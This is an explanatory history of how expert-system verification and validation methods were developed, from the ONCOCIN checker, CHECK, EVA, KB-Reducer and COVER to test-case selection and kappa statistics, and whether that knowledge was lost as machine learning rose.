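# How expert-system verification and validation knowledge was lost as machine learning displaced rule-based AI

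## Expert systems, learned models and what "lost" could mean

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions by applying knowledge people have written down, mostly as if-then rules. The approach grew out of university research in the 1960s and 1970s and spread through industry in the 1980s. Because a wrong rule could cost money or harm a patient, researchers and government agencies developed ways to check that these programs were correct. Machine learning, in which a program learns how to make decisions from examples, has since replaced most rule-based AI, and its practitioners made little use of the older checking methods. Calling this a loss implies both that people stopped using the methods and that the methods were worth having.

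### How a rule base reaches a decision

Suppose a bank wants a program to advise on small loans. An experienced loan officer explains how she decides, and a knowledge engineer, whose job is to turn an expert's knowledge into a form that a program can use, writes two rules:

- Rule 1: if the applicant has held the same job for three years and has missed no payments, then the applicant is reliable.
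- Rule 2: if the applicant is reliable and the repayments come to less than a fifth of income, then approve the loan.

These rules make up the rule base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case and contains no knowledge of banking. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. A steady job and a clean record satisfy Rule 1, so the engine adds "reliable" to the known facts. That new fact and low repayments satisfy Rule 2, so the program recommends approval. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question of whether to approve and finds that Rule 2 could settle it. Rule 2 requires a reliable applicant, so the engine turns to Rule 1, and only then does the program ask the user about jobs and missed payments. The logic is the same in both directions, but the order of work and the questions put to the user differ.

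MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, worked mainly backward. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, explains why the team chose rules. They had first considered a network of linked facts. The project's two experts, the clinical pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and the infectious-disease physician Stanton Axline, found rules easier to understand because a chain of rules gave them a line of reasoning they could criticize. Shortliffe could also use a quick prototype to show them what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting. *Rule-Based Systems*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas, gives a typical rule: if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence,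 with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

The checking methods depended on this arrangement. Because the rules were separate from the engine and had a regular form, a second program could read them and look for faults without running any cases.

### How a learned model does the same job

A learned model is built from training data, which are past cases with recorded outcomes. For the bank, each case would list a borrower's attributes, such as age and years with an employer, and a label of "repaid" or "defaulted". One common kind of learning algorithm builds a decision tree from these cases. It picks the attribute that best separates the defaulters from the rest, splits the cases accordingly, and repeats the process within each group until further splitting gains little. The program then classifies a new applicant by following the branches that match the applicant's attributes. Nobody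 has to specify a threshold such as three years in a job, because the algorithm finds one in the data.

American Express UK did almost exactly this, as Langley and Simon recount in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (1995). A statistical formula already accepted the company's clearly good applicants and rejected the clearly bad ones. The remaining 10 to 15 percent went to loan officers, who predicted defaults among them with no more than 50 percent accuracy. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, and his colleagues built a decision tree from 1,014 training cases with 18 attributes each. The tree had about 20 nodes, used ten of the attributes, and predicted correctly for 70 percent of the borderline applicants. The work took less than a week, and the company began using the tree without further development.

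An accuracy figure means little if it is measured on the cases used to build the model, since a tree with enough branches can fit every chance detail of its training data. The important measure is generalization, the model's performance on cases it was not trained on. To estimate it, developers keep some labelled cases out of training, called the held-out test set, and score the finished model on them. Langley and Simon describe this procedure as standard and add that developers can repeat it with different splits of the data and average the results. They also thought it foolhardy not to have a human expert read the learned rules.

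Such a reading was possible because each path through a decision tree amounts to an if-then rule. Langley and Simon presented machine learning as a way of supplying expert systems with knowledge. At Enichem, an Italian chemical company, researchers had written diagnostic rules for motor pumps by interviewing an expert. They then derived new rules from 209 labelled measurements, found them more accurate, and put them in place of the handwritten ones in the same system. A program that looked for contradictions between rules could have examined either set. It could not have examined a neural network in this way, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the links between simple units. For the older checking tools, the change from readable rules to weights therefore mattered more than the change from handwritten to learned rules.

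### Building the system right, building the right system

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* follows the software engineer Barry Boehm in defining verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Verification checks a program against its specification, or against formal properties it should have. Validation checks whether the program does what its users need.

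Suppose a second loan officer adds Rule 3 to the bank's rule base: if the applicant has moved house twice in the past year, refuse the loan. An applicant with a steady job, a clean record, small repayments and two recent moves now receives both an approval and a refusal. This verification error is called a conflict, in which one permitted input leads to incompatible conclusions. A checking program can find it by comparing the conditions of the rules, but cannot determine which officer was right about people who move house.

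*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real validation error from a hospital project of the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A rule-learning program concluded that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The records supported this rule because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals had used the rule to decide admissions, they would have turned away people who badly needed to be there.

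Neither comparing rules nor using a held-out test set would expose this mistake, since the asthma rule contradicts no other rule and the misleading pattern also holds for test patients drawn from the same records. Caruana and colleagues later trained newer models on 9,847 patients from the project and tested them on another 4,352. Their best model scored 0.857 on a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it still contained the asthma effect. The original team caught the rule because people could read it. They then kept their neural networks, their most accurate models, out of the planned clinical trial because they reasoned that the networks had surely learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

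Whether the asthma effect is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of lecture slides, judges the same model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before it is used to decide treatment. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, had already written that a model may be valid for one application and not for another, a point they took from the literature on mathematical modelling. They describe an expert system as both a piece of software and a model of human expertise. Verification deals mostly with the software and validation with the model, which can be mistaken even when the software is flawless.

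### Four meanings of "lost"

Caruana's slides and the 1993 survey express the same idea 29 years apart. By itself, such a resemblance proves very little about whether knowledge was lost, though it often prompts that claim. Caruana may have read the survey, or both sources may have drawn the idea from statistics.

"Lost" can mean four things. People who could use a method may have forgotten it, or they may know about it but not use it. The method may no longer apply to the systems they build. Or they may have reinvented it without reference to the original. All four can be true of one field at once, because different methods, such as a program that compares rules and a procedure for choosing test cases, may have been lost in different ways.

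If the older work had been forgotten, authors would omit it even when they had good reason to mention it. Surveys of AI testing might leave out expert systems, for example, or papers might present a problem as new when the 1980s literature had something to offer on it. Citation counts are easier to collect than evidence of such omissions, but harder to interpret. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that about 62 percent of the cited papers dated from the previous five years. They define "citational amnesia" as a tendency to cite too little of the good, relevant work from the past, and concede that nobody can measure it directly because only an expert can judge which work was good and relevant.

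Other causes can produce the same figures. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. The average age of a reference in AI fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, while in the rest of computer science it hardly changed. They attribute the fall to the speed of the field rather than to a bias against old work. Their counts make that plausible. AI submissions to the preprint server they studied rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022, and a literature growing that fast will have younger references even if researchers still remember the older work.

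The dates also make it hard to explain the break by a general preference for new papers. In the language papers that Singh and colleagues studied, the share of citations going to work at least ten years old rose, with a dip around 2000, to roughly 30 percent in 2014, then fell to about 17.5 percent in 2021. If machine learning researchers were already ignoring the expert-system literature in the 1990s and 2000s, they did so while a neighbouring field was giving a larger share of its citations to old work. The recent shift toward newer papers may have made rediscovery less likely, but it came too late to have caused the break.

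Comparing specific literatures gives a sharper test. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's output, with the older research on evaluation metrics. It looks at the age of references and counts citations to different research areas. A similar study here would check whether papers on testing neural networks cite papers on testing rule bases. Some specialists certainly remembered the older work, since *A Survey on AI Assurance* (2021) cites publications from 1999 to 2015 on the assurance of expert and knowledge-based systems.

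To show that a method was known but unused, one needs evidence that developers knew about it as well as evidence that they didn't use it. A developer who can describe the method and explain why it was not worth the effort would provide both. Some of the neglect predates the rise of machine learning. Preece cites a 1991 survey in which developers of business expert systems said the technique they used most was inspection, which is in effect human proofreading. Preece considers it arguably the least reliable technique available. If many developers of expert systems never adopted the checking tools, machine learning cannot have displaced a settled practice among them.

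An argument that a method no longer applies has to rest on technical grounds, namely that the method needs an input a learned model doesn't supply. A conflict checker, for example, needs rules, and a neural network has none. Each method has to be assessed separately, so *A Survey on AI Assurance* is too sweeping when it calls standard software verification and validation inadequate for AI systems on the grounds that these systems learn and adapt. Preece gives the example of a vehicle-loading program that must never propose a load so unbalanced that it endangers the operators. An engineer can test a neural network against that requirement as readily as a rule base.

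A claim that engineers reinvented a method independently needs the most evidence. The later method must do the same work by similar means, its developers must not have cited the earlier one, and there must be no intermediate source, such as a software-testing textbook that both groups had read. Missing citations are ambiguous here too, because authors stop crediting ideas that everyone has absorbed, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Boehm's formulas are a small example, since people were already losing track of their origin while using them daily. In 1984 Boehm phrased them as questions about building "the product". In 1993 O'Keefe and O'Leary quoted the version with "system" and credited it to a 1987 paper by O'Keefe and others.

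### An outline from 1980 to 2026

Rules written by experts and rules learned from examples coexisted from the start of the period. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published an early application of rule learning to soybean diseases. Around the same time, the Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, an expert system that configured its computers. Papers on checking rule bases date from 1982, when researchers at Stanford described a checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised on chemotherapy. Workshops and official guidelines followed from the mid-1980s. The AI winter, a collapse of funding and confidence, began in the late 1980s.

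In 1995 Langley and Simon listed learned rule bases in use at banks, steel mills and an observatory, though they thought machine learning might never entirely replace knowledge engineering. Deep neural networks, which stack many layers of units, transformed the field in the early 2010s. From about 2015 machine learning engineers published their own accounts of maintenance costs, and soon afterwards their own tests and proofs for neural networks. In 2026 most people who speak of AI mean learned models, but rule bases remain in use under other names, such as decision tables and business rules.

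## Programs that checked rule bases for errors, 1980 to 1994

The first program for checking a rule base came from the Stanford project that had produced MYCIN. Earlier tools there had found mistakes by running cases. TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, let a doctor who disagreed with a diagnosis trace the rules behind it and correct the faulty one. Running cases required a working system, and even hundreds of them could seldom show that a rule base was free of errors. In 1982, *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, described a program that examined the rules themselves before the system could run. Work on such programs continued for a dozen years, much of it at American companies.

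### The ONCOCIN checker

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients receiving experimental treatments. Each of its rules set one quantity, such as the dose of a drug, from the values of others, and named the drugs and treatments it applied to. The rules had no weights. Once a rule had set a quantity, ONCOCIN tried no other rules for it.

The checker first groups rules that set the same quantity for the same drug in the same treatment. For each group, it builds a table of all the possible combinations of values for the quantities used in the rules' conditions. It then lists the rules that apply to each combination and the values they give. Two rules conflict if they give different values for the same combination, and are redundant if they give the same value. If no rule applies to a combination, one may be missing.

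The published example concerns the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in a treatment called CVP. A system builder had added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had introduced errors. The seven rules in the group used three quantities: whether the patient's blood counts allowed an unreduced dose, the chemotherapy cycle number, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The rules mentioned no cycle number except 1, so the checker had to consider only the values "1" and "other" for each of the two cycle quantities. With two values for blood counts as well, there were 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

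| Combination | Blood counts allow unreduced dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 80 (76 as default) | no problem |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | 667 and 67 | redundancy |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 76 as default | no problem |
| 4 | no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 82 (76 as default) | no problem |
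| 6 | no | no | yes | 600 and 69 | conflict |
| 7 | yes | no | no | 76 as default | no problem |
| 8 | no | no | no | none | missing rule |

In combination 2, Rules 667 and 67 both prescribe 250 milligrams per square metre, reduced for the low blood counts. In combination 6, Rule 600 prescribes 250 milligrams or the previous dose, whichever is smaller, while Rule 69 also reduces the dose for the blood counts. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the patient's dose would have depended on which of the two it tried first.

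Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses for combination 1, but they do not conflict, because Rule 76 is a default rule, which ONCOCIN tries only after all the ordinary rules have failed. The checker took this into account. Both gaps affect patients with low blood counts who are not in their first cycle after radiation. Rule 76 does not cover them, since it requires normal counts. For combination 4, the checker printed the missing rule's conditions in English and left the dose blank for the expert to supply.

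### Why the checker needed an expert

Suwa and colleagues' program could find several kinds of inconsistency, but they considered only conflict certain to be an error, since two rules that prescribe different doses for the same patient cannot both be right. Having two rules that prescribe the same dose causes no harm in ONCOCIN until someone revises one and forgets the other.

In a system that accumulates evidence, however, redundancy can change the answer. MYCIN combined two supporting strengths x and y into x + y(1 − x), so a rule of strength 0.6 entered twice would produce a belief of 0.84. Even there, an expert may create overlap on purpose, writing a general rule and a more specific version of it so that the specific one adds a little weight.

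A combination with no rule is weaker evidence of a mistake. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a 1984 version of the article, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe point out that a table of all combinations will include pregnant males, for whom there is no rule and should be none. But the checker uses only the form of the rules, in which "male" and "pregnant" are values of two different quantities. It cannot distinguish this gap from the one in combination 4, so a person has to decide whether a rule is missing. The article also mentions alcoholic infants, who are ruled out by circumstances rather than by definition. The researchers wanted the program to record such decisions and use them in later checks, but they had not yet built this part in 1984.

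The team ran the checker periodically while writing ONCOCIN's rules, and it suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies it found generally came from rules filed under the wrong drug or treatment. One meaningless combination led the team to realize that several yes-or-no quantities were different values of a single quantity. Suwa and colleagues give no counts, so their article shows that the method could find real mistakes but not how often it did.

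### Four anomalies defined

Later authors used "redundancy" and "conflict" in different senses, which made their programs hard to compare. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (1992), Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh defined both terms in logic. In their scheme, an input is a set of facts that the user supplies, and it is permitted if it contains no combination that experts have declared impossible. Final conclusions are those the system is meant to deliver, such as a dose or a diagnosis. Let C(R, E) be the final conclusions that follow from rule base R and permitted input E.

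A rule r is redundant if C(R, E) = C(R without r, E) for every permitted E. For example, if the rules are that every professor has a PhD, every PhD holder is a graduate, and every professor is a graduate, the third is redundant because it follows from the other two. The definition also covers duplicate rules, rules whose conditions can never hold, and rules whose conclusions nothing uses, such as one that concludes "profesor" because of a misspelling. Deleting the rule is not always the right repair. A rule may look like a general version of another only because its author forgot a condition.

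A rule base contains a conflict, which Preece and colleagues call "ambivalence", if some permitted E leads to every fact in a set that experts have declared incompatible. Preece's 1994 survey of North American work, *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, gives an example in which nobody may be both staff and student. One rule makes teaching assistants staff and another makes enrolled teaching assistants students, so an enrolled teaching assistant is both. At many universities, the error would be in the declaration rather than the rules.

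Rules r₁ to rₙ are circular if the conclusion of each is among the conditions of the next, and the conclusion of rₙ is among the conditions of r₁. For example, the rules "anyone with a degree is a graduate" and "every graduate has a degree" are circular. An inference engine may cycle through such rules forever. Circular rules are harmless if the engine detects repetition and the user can supply one of the facts directly.

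A rule is missing if C(R, E) is empty for some permitted E. If the only rules give small items a low cost and large items a high cost, a medium item gets no cost. Preece's survey instead counts a rule base as deficient when a conclusion that *should* follow does not. A program can test only for the empty case, because the rule base holds no record of what should follow. For example, the check would not detect a rule that gives medium items the wrong cost.

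### CHECK: comparing every pair of rules

The American aerospace company Lockheed built a checker called CHECK for its own expert-system software in the mid-1980s. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues published the first version in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985). Preece and colleagues describe CHECK as filling in three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule. The first table records whether the conditions of two rules are the same, different or opposed, or whether one set contains the other. The second compares their conclusions in the same way. The third marks each case in which one rule's conclusion appears among another rule's conditions.

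The tables then show most of the anomalies. Two rules with the same conditions and conclusion are duplicates. If two rules have the same conclusion but one has extra conditions, the one with extra conditions is redundant. A path through the third table that returns to its starting point is a circular chain. For n rules, CHECK makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 124,750 for 500 rules.

CHECK also looked for signs of incompleteness. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists these signs, which include permitted values that no rule refers to and conditions that nothing can satisfy. Unlike the ONCOCIN checker, CHECK did not search through combinations of values. Nguyen and colleagues write that they analysed a wide variety of rule bases with the program, but Preece and colleagues found no example of a real rule base in the papers.

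In the description of CHECK, the program reported a conflict only when two rules had logically identical conditions and opposite conclusions, although one of the worked examples also counts a pair whose conditions merely overlap. Under either definition, CHECK compared two rules at a time, so it missed any contradiction that arose only after several rules had fired in sequence.

### EVA: proving that a conflict can happen

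Lockheed's next project, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), was far more ambitious. It ran from 1986 to 1993 and aimed to check any knowledge-based system in any expert-system language. EVA translated a rule base into a common logical form and applied a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given statement.

EVA tests a rule for redundancy by removing it, assuming that its conditions hold for an arbitrary individual, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. For the rule that professors are graduates, EVA would assume that somebody is a professor, prove from the other rules that this person has a PhD and is therefore a graduate, and report the removed rule as redundant. The test works for chains of rules of any length.

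EVA checks whether a rule base can produce conflicts, meaning facts that cannot be true together. A basic check covers only direct opposites, such as "male" and "not male". The developer has to declare any other incompatibility, such as the one between "male" and "pregnant". EVA then treats the incompatible facts as a goal and works backward through the rules. Whenever it reaches a fact that only a user could supply, it assumes the fact and adds it to a list. If the proof succeeds, the list describes an input that would produce the conflict.

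Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, in *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, use trucks to illustrate the problem. Under one rule, anything new and big is expensive, and under another, anything broken and big is not expensive. The rules contradict each other only for a truck that is new, big and broken. In their design, EVA asks the developer whether such a truck can exist. If the developer says it can't, EVA stores the combination as a constraint and checks later facts against it. Suwa and colleagues had wanted a similar record of impossible combinations, such as a pregnant male.

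Other declarations let EVA find conflicts between differently worded rules. Given a declaration that a submarine is a kind of ship, EVA could detect that the conclusions "submarine" and "not a ship" contradict each other. The design also included an omission checker, which looked for gaps in a pattern. Given classes for boys, men and women, with boys defined as males aged 12 or under, it would ask the developer whether a class for girls was missing. Another module would test whether a rule was too broad or too narrow by asking the developer about stored examples. A rule that any man can be president of the United States would be too broad because it admits a 22-year-old man. After that was corrected, the rule would still be too narrow because it excludes a 37-year-old American woman.

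Much of this was still a plan when Stachowitz and colleagues described it. They had working prototypes of some modules and were designing others. Preece and colleagues complain that the EVA papers show only toy examples and do not always separate finished work from future work. They conclude that the papers do not establish whether theorem proving was practical for a large working rule base.

### KB-Reducer: listing every route to a conclusion

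Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories began from the opposite end in 1987. EVA searches separately for each declared conflict, whereas his program, KB-Reducer, works forward through the rules once and records every minimal set of inputs that leads to each conclusion. The collection of these sets is the conclusion's label. Preece's survey gives a small example:

- Rule 1: if a or b, then p.
- Rule 2: if c, then q.
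- Rule 3: if p and q, then r.
- Rule 4: if not r, and d, then not p.

The letters a, b, c and d are inputs. KB-Reducer treats an input as false if the user does not supply it, and treats "not r" as true whenever the rules do not produce r.

KB-Reducer first arranges the rules in levels. Rules 1 and 2 depend only on inputs, so they are at level 0. Rule 3 uses their conclusions and is at level 1. Rule 4 depends on whether r holds and is at level 2. This order ensures that when the program reaches a rule, it has already worked out the label of everything the rule's conditions mention. Circular rules cannot be put in levels, so this step exposes them, but somebody must remove the loop before KB-Reducer can continue.

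The labels follow one from another.

| Conclusion | How KB-Reducer obtains the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| p | directly from Rule 1 | {a} or {b} |
| q | directly from Rule 2 | {c} |
| r | by joining each route to p with each route to q | {a, c} or {b, c} |
| not r | by negating the label of r: either c is absent, or both a and b are | {not a, not b} or {not c} |
| not p | by adding d to each route to "not r" | {not a, not b, d} or {not c, d} |

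KB-Reducer then compares the label of p with the label of "not p" by joining one set from each. Joining {a} to {not a, not b, d} would require a to be both true and false, so that combination cannot occur. Joining {b} to the same set is impossible too, because b would have to be both true and false. The other two combinations, {a, not c, d} and {b, not c, d}, contain no contradiction, so the program reports them as potential conflicts.

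To confirm the result by hand, suppose a user supplies a and d but not c. Rule 1 gives p. Without c, Rule 2 cannot give q, so Rule 3 cannot give r. Since r is absent and d is present, Rule 4 gives "not p", which contradicts the conclusion of Rule 1.

A program that compares pairs of rules with equal conditions would miss this fault, because the only rules with opposite conclusions are Rules 1 and 4, and their conditions, "a or b" and "not r and d", have no term in common. The fault appears only when a program traces "not r" back through Rules 3 and 2 to the absence of c. It may still not be a fault in practice. If c always accompanies a and b, an expert can declare the other combinations impossible, which removes both reports.

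KB-Reducer also uses the labels to find redundant rules. It keeps any rule that is the only source of some set in some label and reports the rest as redundant. If p gives q, q gives r, and p also gives r directly, it reports the last two rules, because either one is enough to derive r from p, given the first rule. The engineer may delete either one but not both. Ginsberg's original procedure for this check was faulty because its results depended on the order in which the program computed the labels. A later paper corrected it.

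### The cost of a complete search

For rules without variables, KB-Reducer can in principle find every conflict and every redundancy. In *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, Ginsberg (1988) accepted that any method with this guarantee must be unworkable in the worst case. Each input can be true, false or absent in a set, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs.

Ginsberg did not expect real rule bases to come near this figure, because somebody would have to write rules that distinguished all those cases. His own evidence was encouraging, since KB-Reducer checked a 570-rule system in ten hours of computing time and generated 35,000 sets.

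Boeing extended the program to handle rules containing equations, with more mixed results. *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations* (Williamson and Dahl, 1993) reports that one system of 123 rules took just over five minutes and another of 156 rules roughly 120 hours. On most of the rule bases they tried, the program bogged down while computing labels, before it had looked for any errors. The number of rules was a poor guide to the time needed, which depended heavily on how the rules were connected.

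Preece writes that none of Boeing's systems showed the worst-case growth, which supports Ginsberg's argument. The program was still inconvenient, because a search much smaller than the worst case can take five days. Williamson and Dahl let users stop the computation early and analyse the rules processed so far, which were about two-thirds of the total in the systems that the full method could not handle. Equations were another difficulty, because no program can decide in every case whether a set of equations and logical conditions is consistent. Boeing's developers used quick approximate tests instead, accepting that these would sometimes report false errors and miss real ones.

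Much of the computation in checking a rule base comes from rules that combine several conditions. *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management* (Glover and Greenberg, 1988) gave a method that detects inconsistency and circularity among simple implications in time proportional to the size of the rule base. Few expert systems were that simple. The cytoxan rules, for example, combine several conditions.

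### COVER: cheap checks first, and a search for missing rules

Neither EVA nor KB-Reducer searched for missing rules in general. The ONCOCIN checker did, but only within each of its small groups. A system with k quantities of m possible values each has mᵏ combinations to examine, so a single table for a rule base with 49 quantities of three values each would need about 2.4 × 10²³ rows.

Preece first developed COVER in Britain and continued the work at Concordia University in Montreal with money from Bell Canada. The program reduces the search by combining only quantities that existing rules connect and by trying small combinations before large ones. In an example from Preece and colleagues, the rules classify enrolled people without a degree as undergraduates, people with a degree who are not enrolled as staff, and people with a degree who teach as professors. COVER reports that no rule applies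 to someone who is neither enrolled nor has a degree, so it does not then list separately the people in this group who teach and those who do not. It never tests enrolment and teaching as a pair, because no rule connects them. On the rule base with 49 quantities, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations.

The saving depends on the assumption that the existing rules already connect the facts that are related. If the knowledge engineer never connected two quantities that matter together, COVER may miss the rule that should have connected them. Preece and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that trying every combination would overwhelm the engineer with meaningless suggestions. Both problems arise because the program has no source other than the existing rules for determining which facts are related.

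COVER also divides its checks by how much computing time they need. The simplest look for problems such as conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that nothing uses, and they take time proportional to the number of rules. Comparing pairs of rules takes time proportional to the square of that number. Tracing whole chains of rules, by a method close to KB-Reducer's, can take exponential time. An engineer could run the simple checks in minutes after every few changes and leave the chain checks for major revisions.

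The order also made the reports easier to read. When two rules conflict, every chain that ends in those rules also conflicts, so a single mistake can produce many reports. If the engineer corrects faulty pairs first, the later reports are more likely to point to separate problems.

### Certainty factors and the order of rules

COVER and the ONCOCIN checker both assumed that rules carry no certainty factors, the numerical strengths that MYCIN attached to its conclusions. A system that uses certainty factors can assign some certainty to a statement and some to its opposite, so a conflict is no longer a plain contradiction. Preece and colleagues excluded certainty factors because their meaning was poorly defined. EVA had a limited check that could flag a system for concluding with 80 percent certainty that a risk was high and with 90 percent certainty that it was low. No general method existed,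 so the definitions in logic did not cover MYCIN itself.

The checkers also treated each rule as true regardless of when it fired, but many programmers relied on the order of the rules. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal describe two rules from a Bell Canada system for diagnosing telephone equipment. The first applied when four particular warning lights were on. The second required only three of those lights and recommended replacing fewer parts. The engine tried the rules in the order they were written, so it used the second only when the fourth light was off. COVER had no information about this convention, so it reported the four-light rule as redundant.

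The system gave correct advice, so the report was in one sense a false alarm. But the second rule depended on a condition it did not state, and reordering the rules would have broken the system. Preece and Shinghal considered adding the condition that the fourth light was off. The developers left the rules as they were because stating the condition would have made them more complicated.

The order of questions could also create gaps that did not matter. In the same system, COVER reported a missing rule for the case where a fuse had not blown but the user had answered yes to a later question about replacing it. A technician who found the fuse intact would never reach that question.

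The difficulty was greatest in languages such as OPS5, in which rules add and delete facts as they fire, so each firing changes which rules can fire next. Several groups tried to prove properties of such programs using methods from conventional software engineering. Most succeeded only on toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or packing supermarket bags, and even these took great effort. Preece names one industrial-scale success, at IBM. The proofs also required a formal specification, which developers of expert systems seldom had. Anomaly checkers didn't need a specification to flag a contradiction, which is suspicious whatever the system is for, but without one they could not catch a false rule like the one about asthma.

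### Where the programs stood by 1994

By 1994 COVER had found faults in systems belonging to Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health service. Boeing had used its version of KB-Reducer to analyse seven of its rule bases, but AT&T, where the program originated, never used it operationally. Most developers had no comparable program. In 1992 Preece and colleagues found that few commercial expert-system tools included any verification, and those that did were largely limited to simple checks like those of the ONCOCIN program ten years earlier.

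By the time Preece wrote his survey, EVA, the largest of the projects, was no longer used inside or outside Lockheed. The company had extended it to check several popular expert-system languages, and DARPA, the American military research agency, had paid for a faster version of its algorithm. One of the main reasons EVA was abandoned was that it was written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. Stachowitz and colleagues had chosen Prolog because its built-in theorem prover and database saved them from writing their own, but Prolog software proved hard to move to other computers. At the time of the survey, an outside company was considering whether to rewrite EVA in C, a more widely used language. Preece does not list machine learning among the reasons EVA was abandoned.

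## Testing, workshops and official guidelines, 1985 to 1995

A rule base can be free of conflicts and gaps and still give bad advice. Developers checked the advice by running the system on cases and comparing its answers with an expert's. In 1993 O'Keefe and O'Leary, citing a survey of developers, called this the dominant method of systematic validation. They and others worked out how to choose the cases and what the results could prove. In 1995 two American agencies published detailed instructions for checking expert systems.

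### Choosing the cases

Test cases should cover the range of problems the system will be used on, and O'Keefe and O'Leary considered this coverage more important than the number of cases. A bank that tested its loan program on a thousand applications from salaried employees would not learn how the program treats the self-employed.

The proportions of test cases also matter. About 2 to 5 percent of American firms went bankrupt in any year, so a program that predicted survival for every firm would score at least 95 percent on cases drawn in their natural proportions, without finding a single failure. O'Keefe and O'Leary warned that a figure such as "90% correct" could be meaningless because it depended on which cases the tester had chosen.

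Records of past cases are also flawed when the experts' own decisions influenced the outcomes. If a bank's expert predicts that a company will soon be in trouble and the bank withdraws its support, the withdrawal contributes to the company's later trouble, so that trouble is poor evidence that the prediction was right. The pneumonia records that made asthma look protective had the same flaw.

Experts also make mistakes. One of the two authors helped build a personnel selection system and found test cases in which the original expert had missed or misread something. A developer who counted every disagreement with the expert as an error would have scored some of the system's correct answers as wrong.

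One remedy was to have other experts judge the answers without knowing which came from the program. O'Keefe and O'Leary call this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge try to tell a machine's answers from a person's. In MYCIN's evaluation, published in 1979, the program and nine other "experts" each analysed ten cases. Eight evaluators then rated each of the 100 results as what they would have done themselves, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. Hiding the source prevents bias from judges who expect too much or too little of a computer. These tests took so much of the experts' time that developers normally ran them only once, shortly before release.

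### What a score could prove

O'Keefe and O'Leary work through an example in which a system and an expert each sort 20 cases into categories A, B and C. Converted from proportions to numbers of cases, their results are:

| | Expert chose A | Expert chose B | Expert chose C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System chose A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| System chose B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| System chose C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
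| Total | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

The two agree on 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 cases, a proportion of 0.65. But both choose A in 13 cases out of 20, so they would often agree even if their choices had nothing to do with the case in hand. The proportion of agreement to expect by chance is

0.65 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.4875.

A statistic called kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this figure, as a share of the most by which it could:

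kappa = (0.65 − 0.4875) / (1 − 0.4875) = 0.317.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. O'Keefe and O'Leary put its standard error here at 0.196, so the result is 1.62 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require. (The formula in the textbook they cite gives 0.169, or 1.88 standard errors, also too few.) The system agreed with the expert in almost two-thirds of the cases, but this doesn't show that it did better than chance. The test doesn't show that it did no better than chance either, and the same proportions over 40 cases would have passed.

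For systems that produce a number, such as a rating of a company's finances, they recommend taking the difference between the system's figure and the expert's in each case and calculating a confidence interval for the average difference. If the interval includes zero, the system does not differ significantly from the expert. But testing fewer cases widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero, so a developer can make a poor system pass by testing it less. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that results from small samples need careful interpretation. They also report an objection from Hilden and Habbema, who thought developers should have to prove a system good instead of assuming it good until a test showed otherwise.

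The choice of assumption determines who bears the risk of a mistake. Rejecting a valid system wastes its builder's time and money, while accepting an invalid one can do its users far more harm. Users of XCON, a program that configured computers, could tolerate a high risk because people had done the job poorly before it. For a medical system, O'Keefe and O'Leary wanted the users' risk to be virtually zero, but admitted that this was very difficult to show.

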